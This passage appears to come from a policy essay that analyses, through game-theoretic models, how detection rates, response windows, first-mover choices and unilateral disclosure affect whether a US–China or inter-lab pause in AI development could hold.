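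Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of evasion is harder to interpret than they acknowledge. Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. These cases show that export controls leak and that prosecutors and reporters find some of the leaks, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from the detected cases alone. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute spans a wide range, and at its upper end, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute by the end of 2025.

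Their argument is also in some tension with their remedy, which is to deny China chips and chipmaking tools. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three make high-bandwidth memory, and one fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips. If Washington could police those suppliers well enough to deny a rival chips, it could also use them to count the chips that a rival receives.

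Inspectors could check declared data centres fairly well if both governments let them in, which neither does now. Their chances of finding undeclared ones are poor and getting worse.

### How much detection is enough

A threat to retaliate deters cheating only if the other side can detect it. Abraham and colleagues make this point with a second version of their model, in which the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. The countries could agree to hold back until one accelerates, after which both would accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and steady development benefits them more than racing in the meantime, this can keep both to the agreement, but only if each can detect the other's defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement by how much defecting first improves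 a side's chance of winning. Neither work estimates how fast detection has to be.

Gan calculates whether the hidden side gains by cheating. Both parties accept the same detection rate, m, which is the expected number of reliable findings per month if a party is cheating. The response window, w, is the number of months the other party has to respond to a breakout. Findings arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw), so the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

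If the other party catches it in time and restarts, the cheat ends up in a joint race and gets 1.0. If not, it gets 3.2. On average, then, cheating pays

1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) = 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw).

Complying pays 2.5. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if 2.2e^(−mw) is at most 1.5. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this last number ξ, and it measures how tempting an unanswered breakout is compared with mutual restraint. The condition for deterrence is then

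m ≥ ξ/w.

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months, and the chance of catching a breakout in time would be only 32 per cent. Even this low chance is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat stands to lose 1.5 if the other side catches it and to gain only 0.7 if not. It therefore needs better than two-to-one odds of success for cheating to be worthwhile.

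At the threshold detection rate, a party that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Few governments would stake their security on a system with that failure rate, even if the incentives were sound. If A wanted no more than a 10 per cent chance of missing a breakout, it would need 0.192 findings a month, six times the threshold rate. A detection system can therefore deter a calculating rival and still probably miss cheating by a reckless one, or by one that values a breakout more than A supposes.

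### When one side is easier to catch

Gan gives both parties the same m, but A is easier to watch than B. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates, and do not come from Gan. Suppose that if A cheated, B would make 0.20 reliable findings a month, or one every five months on average. If B cheated, A would make 0.01 a month, or one about every eight years. Everything else stays the same, including the 12-month window.

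B would have a 91 per cent chance of catching A in time, since 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.91. Cheating would bring A 1.20 on average, far less than the 2.5 it gets by complying. A would have only an 11 per cent chance of catching B in time, so cheating would bring B 2.95 on average, more than the 2.5 it gets by complying. The table adds some rates in between.

| Findings per month if a party cheats | Chance of timely detection | Average payoff from cheating | Better choice |
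| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (B) | 11% | 2.95 | Cheat |
| 0.0319 (threshold) | 32% | 2.50 | Either |
| 0.05 | 45% | 2.21 | Comply |
| 0.10 | 70% | 1.66 | Comply |
| 0.20 (A) | 91% | 1.20 | Comply |

Each party's decision depends only on how likely the other is to catch it, so the average of the two rates is irrelevant, even though at 0.105 it is more than three times the threshold. Making A more visible does nothing to deter B. If A became so open that B would discover any breakout within days, cheating would bring A almost exactly 1.0 but would still bring B 2.95.

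In this example, being hard to watch therefore lets B gain 0.45 by cheating. B may never collect that gain, though, because A can do the same calculation. If A expects B to cheat, pausing gives A an expected payoff of only about 0.65 (0.6 if it misses the breakout, which is likely, and 1.0 if it catches it), while racing gives it 1.0. So A races, B races too, and both miss out on the 2.5 they could have had, which leaves B worse off for being hard to watch.

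Improving A's view of B enough to raise B's rate from 0.01 to 0.032 would fix this. The new rate would still be less than a sixth of A's, so the two sides do not have to be equally visible, as long as the less visible one is above its own threshold.

B would also comply at 0.01 if it valued a breakout at less than about 2.69, compared with 3.2 in the example. B's leaders might value a breakout less if they came to fear the technology more, as Katzke and Futerman expect rational leaders to do. A could not easily confirm that change.

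The last way to make up for a low detection rate is a longer response window. At 0.01 findings a month, B complies if the window is at least 38 months. The window could be that long, because Gan's 12-month figure is for a cheat that secretly runs its whole normal research programme, and a programme of that size would run mostly in data centres that outsiders can already see from space. If B used only chips that nobody knew about, it would be harder to catch but also much slower. If B needed the decade that the AI Futures Project expects for a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, A would have a 70 per cent chance of finding out even at 0.01 findings a month, and B's payoff from cheating would be only 1.66.

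This is probably the best reason to think that a pause could hold even though B is hard to watch. B cannot have both the low detection rate of a hidden project and the speed of an open one. But the decade-long window assumes far better chip tracking than exists today. The more compute B can hide, the shorter the window, and once it falls below 38 months, B does better by cheating. A therefore needs to estimate B's detection rate and response window together for each kind of breakout B might attempt.

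### Why the response window shrinks

Even a pause that starts with enough detection may later have too little, because the response window shortens as the pause goes on. In Gan's calibration, A is the leader and B is six months behind. If A stops and B secretly carries on, B needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the gap suggests, because it depends so much on A. At first, 81 per cent of B's progress comes from ideas that spread from A, but B gains less and less from them as it catches up and has less left to learn. It has to close the rest of the gap with its own research, which is slow.

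In a pause that both sides keep, the gap in capability stays the same while the stock of chips grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training a new model, and that doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so research capacity doubles every year. If B waits a year before breaking out, it has the same distance to cover with twice the research capacity, and needs 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. The time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up B's own research but not the spread of ideas from A.

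The required detection rate is 0.383 divided by the window, so it rises as the window shrinks. The last two columns below apply the formula to a rival that starts just above the threshold, at 0.04 findings a month, and to B, at 0.01.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cheating pays at 0.04 | Cheating pays at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 2.36 | 2.95 |
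| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 2.46 | 2.99 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 2.56 | 3.02 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 2.66 | 3.05 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 2.75 | 3.08 |

A rival at 0.04 would comply at the start but have reason to cheat before the end of the first year, even though nothing visible had changed and its detection rate and the leader's advantage were the same. A, at 0.20, has a much larger margin and would remain deterred until its own window fell below two months.

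In Gan's model, the parties respond by paying for more monitoring as the pause goes on. But at the price he assumes, neither party will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month, because beyond that the pause is worth less to it than racing. The required rate reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.89 months. After that, the parties could still deter a breakout but would rather race than pay for it, so cooperation in the example ends even though nobody has cheated.

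The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation would never begin. If chips doubled every three months instead of six, it would end at month 10.9. If a party needed one month to restart its programme after cheating is found, the pause would end at month 14.8, and if it needed two, at month 10.9. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how such a delay could arise when an agreement builds the limits into the chips themselves. If one side has secretly worked out how to get round the limits, the other may need longer to unlock its own chips, which gives the cheat more time. Gan finds that cooperation would last longer, until month 25.5, if both sides agreed to do as much safety research as the leader and verified it,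 because the pause would be safer and therefore more valuable.

If B had as much compute as A and was still six months behind, it would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline price, such a pause could not start. This matters more for a pause between two American companies than for one between the United States and China, because competing laboratories may well have similar amounts of compute.

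Gan also finds some support for Dodge and Hochberg's worry about a China that is behind. In the main example, each country expects half the control in an open race. If the leader expected 55 per cent instead, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating. Its ξ would rise from 0.38 to 0.48, and cooperation would end at month 10.8.

Gan assumes that compute would keep growing during a pause, but companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. They would still want chips for serving customers, though, and those chips can later help with a breakout.

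### Where the calculation can fail

Detection deters B only if A would restart after detecting a violation. In the example A would, because a joint race gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But Dodge and Hochberg's account of Versailles describes a case in which detection did not deter. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty, so m in Gan's terms was high, but they lacked the will to enforce the treaty.

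If A believes that a race would probably end in catastrophe, it might reasonably hesitate to answer B's breakout with one of its own, because that could be worse than letting B go ahead. Gan tests this by replacing the mild risks in the example with those of the scenario behind his calibration, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause carries 2.3 per cent. At the start of the pause, A would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter B. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. The shrinking window then ends cooperation at month 10.4.

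Fear of superintelligence makes B less likely to cheat, but it also makes A less likely to respond if B does, which complicates the hopeful argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. The pause holds if both are equally afraid. If A is much more frightened than B, B still has a motive to cheat and A can't credibly threaten to respond, so the two are back in something like Subversion.

Both sides racing remains an equilibrium even with a credible threat and excellent detection. Suppose A could watch B as well as B watches A, at 0.20 findings a month, but expected B to race from the first day. A would get about 0.96 by pausing and 1.0 by racing at once, because if it paused it would usually find out and restart but would sometimes be too late. Detection can make it safe for B to keep a pause that it expects A to keep, but it can't create that expectation. Each side needs another reason to expect the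 other to pause, such as seeing it stop.

The last difficulty works in A's favour. B's lead would be temporary in Gan's own calibration, although he assumes that B wins something decisive by overtaking A's frozen models. If B broke out on the first day and A did nothing for the full 36 months, B would pass those models after a year. But it would then have nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of A's pace. A would restart on schedule, overtake B and, at month 39.6, still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

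So if all that matters is who arrives first, B's breakout is not decisive. It would not be worth 3.2, and B's low detection rate might do no harm. If a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as there is some reason to think, the original calculation stands. Dodge and Hochberg note that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A government that had such a model to itself for two years could do a great deal of damage before its rival caught up.

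A's faster research is reassuring only if A is ahead. If B is ahead, a secret advance by B widens a lead that A already had little chance of closing, and A would have to detect the advance early to respond usefully.

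## Deciding which side should stop first

Even if each side would pause once it was confident that the other had, someone still has to make the first move. A and B could agree to stop on the same day, or one could stop and count on the other to notice and follow. Both plans depend heavily on how quickly each side learns that the other has stopped, and those delays are very different for A and B.

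### Two firms that both want to stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that start level and advance at the same steady speed. A firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at an average rate of λ per unit of time. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and each keeps earning from what it has built. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

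If λ is greater than α, the firms face something like an assurance game, because continuing alone would endanger a firm's profits faster than it would raise them. If each firm could see without delay that the other had stopped, both would stop immediately in every equilibrium, because whichever stopped first would know that the other was about to follow.

The problem is that each firm learns of the other's stop only after a random delay, which averages 1/ω. The rate ω measures how visible a stop is, and is separate from m, the rate at which cheating is detected. Reports of a stop are always true, but a firm that has received none can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

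Suppose a firm earns profits of 1 per unit of time today. If both firms race forever, profits grow at α − β. After discounting and allowing for disaster, the value of racing forever is

1 / (r + λ − α + β).

Suppose instead that the firm stops first. Until its rival finds out, its profits shrink at rate β and the risk continues. Once the rival finds out, it stops too, and from then on the firm's profits are steady and safe, which makes each unit of them worth 1/r. The value of stopping first is therefore

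(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω).

Setting the two values equal and multiplying out leaves ω(λ − α + β) = rα. Stopping first is better than racing forever if ω is above the threshold

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Racing forever is then worth 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. A firm that is sure its rival would follow gains by stopping first if the rival takes less than 15 time units on average to notice.

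This threshold is surprisingly low, since in a race a disaster arrives after one time unit on average. At the threshold, the chance that the rival notices before a disaster is only one in sixteen. Even a small chance of permanent safety is worth taking, because permanent safety from today would be worth 10, compared with 1.18 for a race. The threshold falls further if the technology is more dangerous or if a rival's progress does more harm to profits. It rises if the firm gains more from its own progress or is more impatient.

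Below the threshold, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria, and racing forever ends in certain disaster. Above the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they may hold out for a while, but the faster news travels, the less a firm gains by outlasting its rival.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would follow. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that would never stop, whatever it saw. It might be reckless, or its leaders might think the danger is exaggerated. If a firm believes there is a probability p that its rival is willing to stop, the odds are p/(1 − p). In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh called this belief "trust".

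Against a rival that never stops, stopping first is worth 0.74, which is 0.44 less than racing. If the rival is willing to stop and ω is 0.5, stopping first is worth 3.24, which is 2.07 more than racing. The firm should therefore stop first if the odds that its rival is willing are above 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21, which is a 17 per cent chance.

Stopping together on an agreed date takes less trust, but a firm may be tempted to keep racing past the date and stop only once it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If the rival is willing to stop, waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 to the firm, compared with 10 for stopping on the date, so the firm loses 4.55 by waiting. If the rival would never stop, waiting saves the firm 0.44. The firm should keep to the date if the odds that its rival is willing are above 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096, which is equivalent to a 9 per cent chance.

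These two boundaries give three regions at ω = 0.5. When trust is low, with odds below 0.096, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. When trust is medium, with odds between 0.096 and 0.21, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When trust is high, with odds above 0.21, one firm would stop first rather than race forever. Two willing firms can still fail to coordinate and race forever, but the chance of this is at most (0.21/odds)², or about 4 per cent if each thinks the other is as likely as not to be willing to stop.

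Faster news moves the two boundaries in opposite directions. A firm that stops first learns sooner whether its rival has stopped, so it needs less trust to go first. A firm that waits for confirmation also learns sooner, so it loses less by waiting and needs more trust to keep to an agreed date. The table applies the paper's formulas at several news speeds.

| Visibility of a stop (ω) | Average delay | Odds needed to stop first | Odds needed to keep an agreed date |
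| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 20 | Never worthwhile | 0.074 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.23 |

(The last column stays at 0.074 when news is slow because the firm is then more tempted to stop slightly late than to wait for confirmation.)

Making both firms somewhat more visible can do harm. At odds of 0.09, two firms can stop together if ω is below about 0.43. Above that, each would rather wait for the other, but neither gains by stopping first until ω reaches about 1.79, so between those values they race to disaster. However fast news travels, a firm needs odds of at least 0.049 before it will stop first, because a rival that never stops would not respond even to instant news.

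### When one side's stop is easier to see

Fudenberg and Koh solve only the case in which both firms are equally visible. The analysis below extends their work by applying their formulas to A and B separately. It does not solve for an equilibrium, which would also require working out what each party concludes from the other's silence. As an invented example, suppose B learns of a stop by A at rate 2, or after half a time unit on average, while A learns of a stop by B at rate 0.05, or after 20 time units on average.

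A is the natural first mover, because a party that stops first needs its rival to find out, and A's stop is easier to see. Stopping first is worth 6.27 to A if B is willing to follow, and A gains by it once the probability that B is willing exceeds about 8 per cent (odds of 0.086). For B, stopping first is worth 1.07, which is less than the 1.18 it gets from racing. B would not go first even if it were certain that A would follow, because A would race for too long before learning that B had stopped.

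A's openness did not deter B from cheating, but it helps A in starting a pause, because B can see A's decision and respond to it.

An agreed date works less well for this pair. Each party is tempted to wait for the other, and how tempted it is depends on how visible the other's stop is. A would keep the date if it put the odds of B stopping at 0.074 or higher, since waiting to confirm B's stop would take far too long. B would need odds of 0.23, or a chance of 18 per cent, because it could easily wait and see whether A had stopped. If A goes first, B can see that A has stopped before stopping itself, so it doesn't need to trust A.

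Going first is still dangerous for A. If λ is 1 and news reaches B at rate 2, there is a one in three chance of a disaster before B learns that A has stopped. Stopping together would avoid that risk, so it is the better plan if B trusts A enough to stop on the agreed date. If B went first, the chance of a disaster before A noticed would be 95 per cent.

The running example supports the same conclusion. In its assurance-game version, A should join a simultaneous pause only if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above 44 per cent. If B can see A's choice before making its own, A should stop first if the chance that B will follow is above 21 per cent. Stopping gives A 2.5 if B follows and 0.6 if B does not, compared with 1.0 in a joint race. The threshold falls by about half because A can no longer expect to get 2.0 by racing while B pauses.

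Few advocates of a pause ask one side to stop alone. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, as writing that the aim is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". It also quotes David Krueger, who proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Both want each side to be bound only if the others are. That protects A from being the only one to stop, but it doesn't settle who stops first. If A and B each promise to stop when they see the other stop, both will keep racing while they wait. A conditional agreement between unequal parties could avoid this by having A stop on the agreed date and B stop as soon as it has confirmed that A did. A would be exposed only while B checked.

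These numbers depend on parameters that Fudenberg and Koh chose as an illustration, and "never" is too strong a word for B in general. If the technology were twice as dangerous, with λ at 2, B would stop first if it thought there was more than a 58 per cent chance that A was willing. A would need only 3 per cent. The thresholds therefore change with the danger, but A's is still lower than B's.

The result also assumes that news of a stop is conclusive. If A announced a halt, B would hear of it within minutes but might reasonably suspect a trick. The rate of 2 therefore has to describe how soon B is convinced that A has stopped. Because of A's staff and press, B would probably be convinced much sooner than A would be if B stopped, though a government that distrusts American companies may still take some convincing.

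### If either side can restart

The biggest weakness is the assumption that a stop is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that a firm that stopped would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure, which might cost too much. But an AI pause is meant to keep those intact, with the chips still serving customers and many of the researchers working on safety. The stops of July 2026 were easy to reverse. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the hacking incident had forced his company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rivals could learn from his remark that OpenAI had stopped, but not how long the stop would last.

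Being able to restart makes it safer for A to stop first, because A can resume if B doesn't follow. But B could also stop when A does, wait, and then restart in secret. Deterring that depends on how well A can see B, not on how visible A is.

Whether B would want to restart depends on which game it is playing. In *Racing to Ruin* it would not, because λ is greater than α, so advancing alone is never worth the danger. With the running example's original payoffs it would, so B would see A stop and carry on. A has to count such a B as a rival that never stops when judging the odds. The case is harder if B sincerely stops and then changes its mind, perhaps because a year of safety research has made a breakout look less risky.

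Even if B were honest and stopped as soon as it saw that A had stopped, A would still wait 20 time units on average to learn of it. This delay is harmless in the original model, because A has no decisions left to make. But if A can restart, it has to decide how long to wait, and if it restarts too soon, it will end a pause that both sides were keeping.

In a follow-up paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to restart after stopping. Each firm can choose any speed from a halt to a full race and change it at any time. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is beyond a safety threshold, which advances steadily on its own. The firms can therefore avoid all risk by pacing, which here means advancing no faster than the threshold.

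In one version of the model, each firm's internal progress stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time. A firm that cheats can use that time to build a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing in response. If the danger is moderate, the firms can sustain pacing only if the hidden period is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, safety advancing at half the speed of a full race, and a constant danger of 0.9 whenever the frontier is beyond safety, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 time units. The firms could sustain pacing with any delay if the danger were 1 or more, but not even with full openness if it were below 0.5.

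Both firms in the paper have the same detection delay. But the formula compares what a cheat gains before and after its rival finds out, so when the delays differ, whether B gains by speeding up depends on how long A takes to detect it. This agrees with Gan's result for breakouts, although the two models rest on quite different assumptions. A's visibility can help start a pause between rivals who can restart, but it can't keep B in one.

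### Whether the side behind should go first

In *Racing to Ruin* the two firms start level. If one is behind, that might matter more than which one is easier to watch. A post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, argues that the laggard should stop first. The post, *pause from behind losing heroically*, imagines a race to superintelligence in which the winner either takes complete control of the world or loses control of its system, which then kills everyone. The longer the winner has paused along the way, the less likely it is to lose control. A laggard that is bound to lose would rather lose to a careful leader than to a hurried one, so it should stop and prove that it has. The leader then has nobody chasing it and can pause as well.

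The argument holds only if the laggard has almost no chance of winning by racing on, prefers the leader's victory to a takeover by AI, and expects little from finishing second. The leader must also be able to see that the laggard has stopped, and be far enough ahead to notice a restart and still win.

The laggard's conditions are hard to meet. In Gan's calibration, B is only six months behind, which few governments would regard as hopeless. In the case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, B races because a cautious leader gives it its best chance of winning. In May 2026 the post's author added a note mostly disowning the argument, because AI might not advance smoothly enough for it to work and a short pause would probably not make superintelligence safe.

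Deciding who should stop first is harder when the side that is behind is also harder to watch, as with the United States and China. If A, the side that is easier to watch, were also behind, it would be the first choice on both grounds, and it could stop and quickly prove that it had. But when B is behind and stops first, A has no reason to relax until it learns of the halt, so B would have to open itself to inspection at the same time as it stopped.

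*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests almost the opposite. In the main version of its model, where each firm can see the other's progress, there is an equilibrium in which the leader slows down and the follower races until the two are level, and then both keep to the slower pace. The follower's progress adds no danger in this model because only the most advanced firm can cause a disaster. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and would be less willing to wait.

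Fudenberg and Koh also work out what happens if the leader tries this and the follower does not co-operate. In their example, a leader with a small head start slows to the pace of safety research and lets its rival catch up, then has to resume racing because the rival never slows. It ends up with 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced throughout. By the same formulas, it would get about 0.370 if the rival slowed too. So a leader that can restart should try this if it thinks the chance of success is above about 17 per cent, because it loses only 0.005 if the attempt fails and gains about 0.025 if it succeeds.

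That favours A stopping first when A is ahead, though a government may value its lead for reasons that a firm's profits don't capture. It also assumes that the leader can tell when its rival has caught up and whether the rival has then slowed down. If B is the follower, A might not learn either until B has already passed it.

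## Choosing what one side should disclose on its own

Even if A stops first and B can see that it has, A will still struggle to see what B is doing. One response is unilateral transparency, in which A discloses more about itself without waiting for B to promise the same. A might hope this would calm B or encourage it to follow. Depending on what A discloses, the disclosure can reassure B that A is keeping the pause, but it can also give B know-how or show B whether it is ahead or behind, and by how much.

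| What A discloses | Reassures B? | Hands over know-how? | Shows who is ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance, such as power readings from its data centres | Yes, if B can check it | Very little | Very little |
| Capability, such as test results for unreleased models | Partly, if the results stay flat during the pause | A little | Yes |
| Methods, such as code and training recipes | Yes, because B can see what A's researchers are doing | A great deal | Yes |

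A can sometimes prove compliance without revealing what its models can do. For example, on the day the pause begins, A could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finished but unreleased model, a short code computed from the model's file. Any further training would change the code. If A later released one of these models, an auditor could use the code to confirm that A had not trained it since then, so that B does not mistake the release for a breach.

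### What makes a disclosure convincing

A party that plans to cheat also wants its rival to think it honest, so a disclosure persuades only if a cheat would find it too damaging to make. Political scientists call such a disclosure a costly signal. Andrew Kydd based his theory of reassurance on this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Some states want to cooperate as long as others do, and some would exploit anyone who trusted them, but outsiders can't tell which is which. Kydd argues that a trustworthy state can prove itself through concessions that an untrustworthy one would find too risky. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without demanding cuts in return.

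In the running example, such a gesture has to be large to be convincing. Suppose the pause comes in two steps, and each side sees what the other did in the first before deciding on the second. A cheat can comply in the first step and break out in the second, or break out at once and face a race in the second. If the first step carries a share s of the stakes, pretending to be honest is worth 2.5s + 3.2(1 − s) to the cheat, and breaking out at once is worth 3.2s + 1.0(1 − s). The cheat will pretend unless s is above about 76 per cent. A company that suspended one small project would prove very little. A halt to all training would prove more, and a government can make that kind of gesture unilaterally, as the Soviet Union did when it suspended nuclear tests in 1985.

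This works only if the rival can see the first step. B could make a large and sincere gesture and convince nobody.

The gesture also has to lower a cheat's payoff more than an honest party's. Suppose A spends money on a gesture that gets B to pause instead of race. If A is honest, its payoff rises from 1.0 to 2.5, a gain of 1.5. If A plans an unanswered breakout, its payoff rises from 1.0 to 3.2, a gain of 2.2. A cheat would therefore pay more for B's trust than an honest party would, so spending money doesn't show that A is honest. To show that, the gesture has to make cheating itself less rewarding.

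Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach the same conclusion about a related problem. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a war to prevent that lead. They do not model a pause, but the difficulty is similar because one side has to make a promise that it will later have a strong reason to break.

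In their games, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c. If B holds back, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it hurts B more than a war would.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost. A bears a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, whatever it does with its advantage. If A ties its hands, it bears a cost only if it breaks its word, perhaps through a loss of reputation. A bears a reducible cost in advance and recovers it by keeping its word, as with a deposit. Sunk and instalment costs can't show that A is restrained, because an aggressive state has even more reason to avoid a war and will bear any cost that a restrained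 one would. The other two can work if exploiting the advantage would cost A at least V. Even an aggressive A would then keep its word, and B could safely hold back without learning which kind of state it faced.

For a pause, this means that A only has to make cheating unprofitable. It doesn't have to prove that it is trustworthy, which no signal can do in the basic games. But a penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that advanced AI had made much richer, and an aggressive government can replace a restrained one. In the model, B holds back only if the chance of such a change is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. If those losses were 2 and 10, the limit would be 20 per cent.

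Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, since each would probably be too weak alone. The United States could keep up regular diplomacy, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could get a closer view of secret weapons programmes and more control over decisions to use force. They warn that some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest such weapons were coming.

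Their more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a system that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. The United States could also keep many of its chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it broke its word.

A deposit of chips could also support a pause, but the running example suggests that B should make it. A already does better by complying, while B gains 0.45 by cheating and has only an 11 per cent chance of being caught in time. If B lost its deposit only if it was caught in time, the deposit would have to be worth about 4.0, more than the breakout itself. If B also lost it when caught at any later point in a three-year pause, and evidence kept arriving at the same rate, about 1.5 would be enough. A party that is harder to watch therefore has to make a larger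 deposit.

### When showing capability does harm

If A discloses its capability and B believes it, B may become more dangerous as a result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful technology. Each has some research capability and decides how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. The state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner deploys the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms both.

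If each state learns the other's capability, the leader has room to be careful when the gap is wide, but both cut back on safety when it is narrow. The effect is strongest when the better performer always wins. In that case, suppose a win is worth 1, losing to the rival 0.1 and a disaster 0, and full safety lowers performance by one unit. The race then ends in disaster 89 per cent of the time when the gap in capability is 0.1, and 50 per cent of the time when it is 0.45. When the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader takes no risk.

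Whether public knowledge helps on balance depends on how decisive a small lead is. For one set of parameter values, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when their measure of decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and so could be very decisive. A would then have good reason not to disclose its capability to a rival close behind it.

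A wide gap between the rivals can still be dangerous. In this example, when the better performer always wins, the laggard never puts more than a tenth of the possible effort into safety, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the basic model, where only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real AI race, though, the laggard's own training run might cause one, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects safety.

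Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two events from October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans built faster instead, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the boast might have worked if Khrushchev had backed it with proof. But the launch of Sputnik that same month was public proof of Soviet capability, and it started the space race. They attribute the difference to the two countries really being close in satellites. This is plausible, but they chose the cases to illustrate the model, and the cases do not test it.

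A laboratory that warns of a danger also reveals something about its own capabilities. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. The warning gives a rival a reason for caution, because the danger is real, but also a reason to hurry, because the laboratory may have made an advance. Rivals do react to news of a possible advance. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

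In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they publish 18 per cent of their dangerous findings, compared with 28 per cent for the others. If laboratories can also report to defenders in confidence, the rival speeds up after 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. A larger reward for public warnings produces more of them, but the rival then speeds up after every one, and accidents become more likely than if nobody had warned.

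Unlike the rival Ding considers, B has agreed to a pause and would break it by speeding up. A therefore has even more reason to send dangerous findings to defenders privately.

### Whether to publish the research itself

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for much more disclosure. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Companies would still protect customer data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

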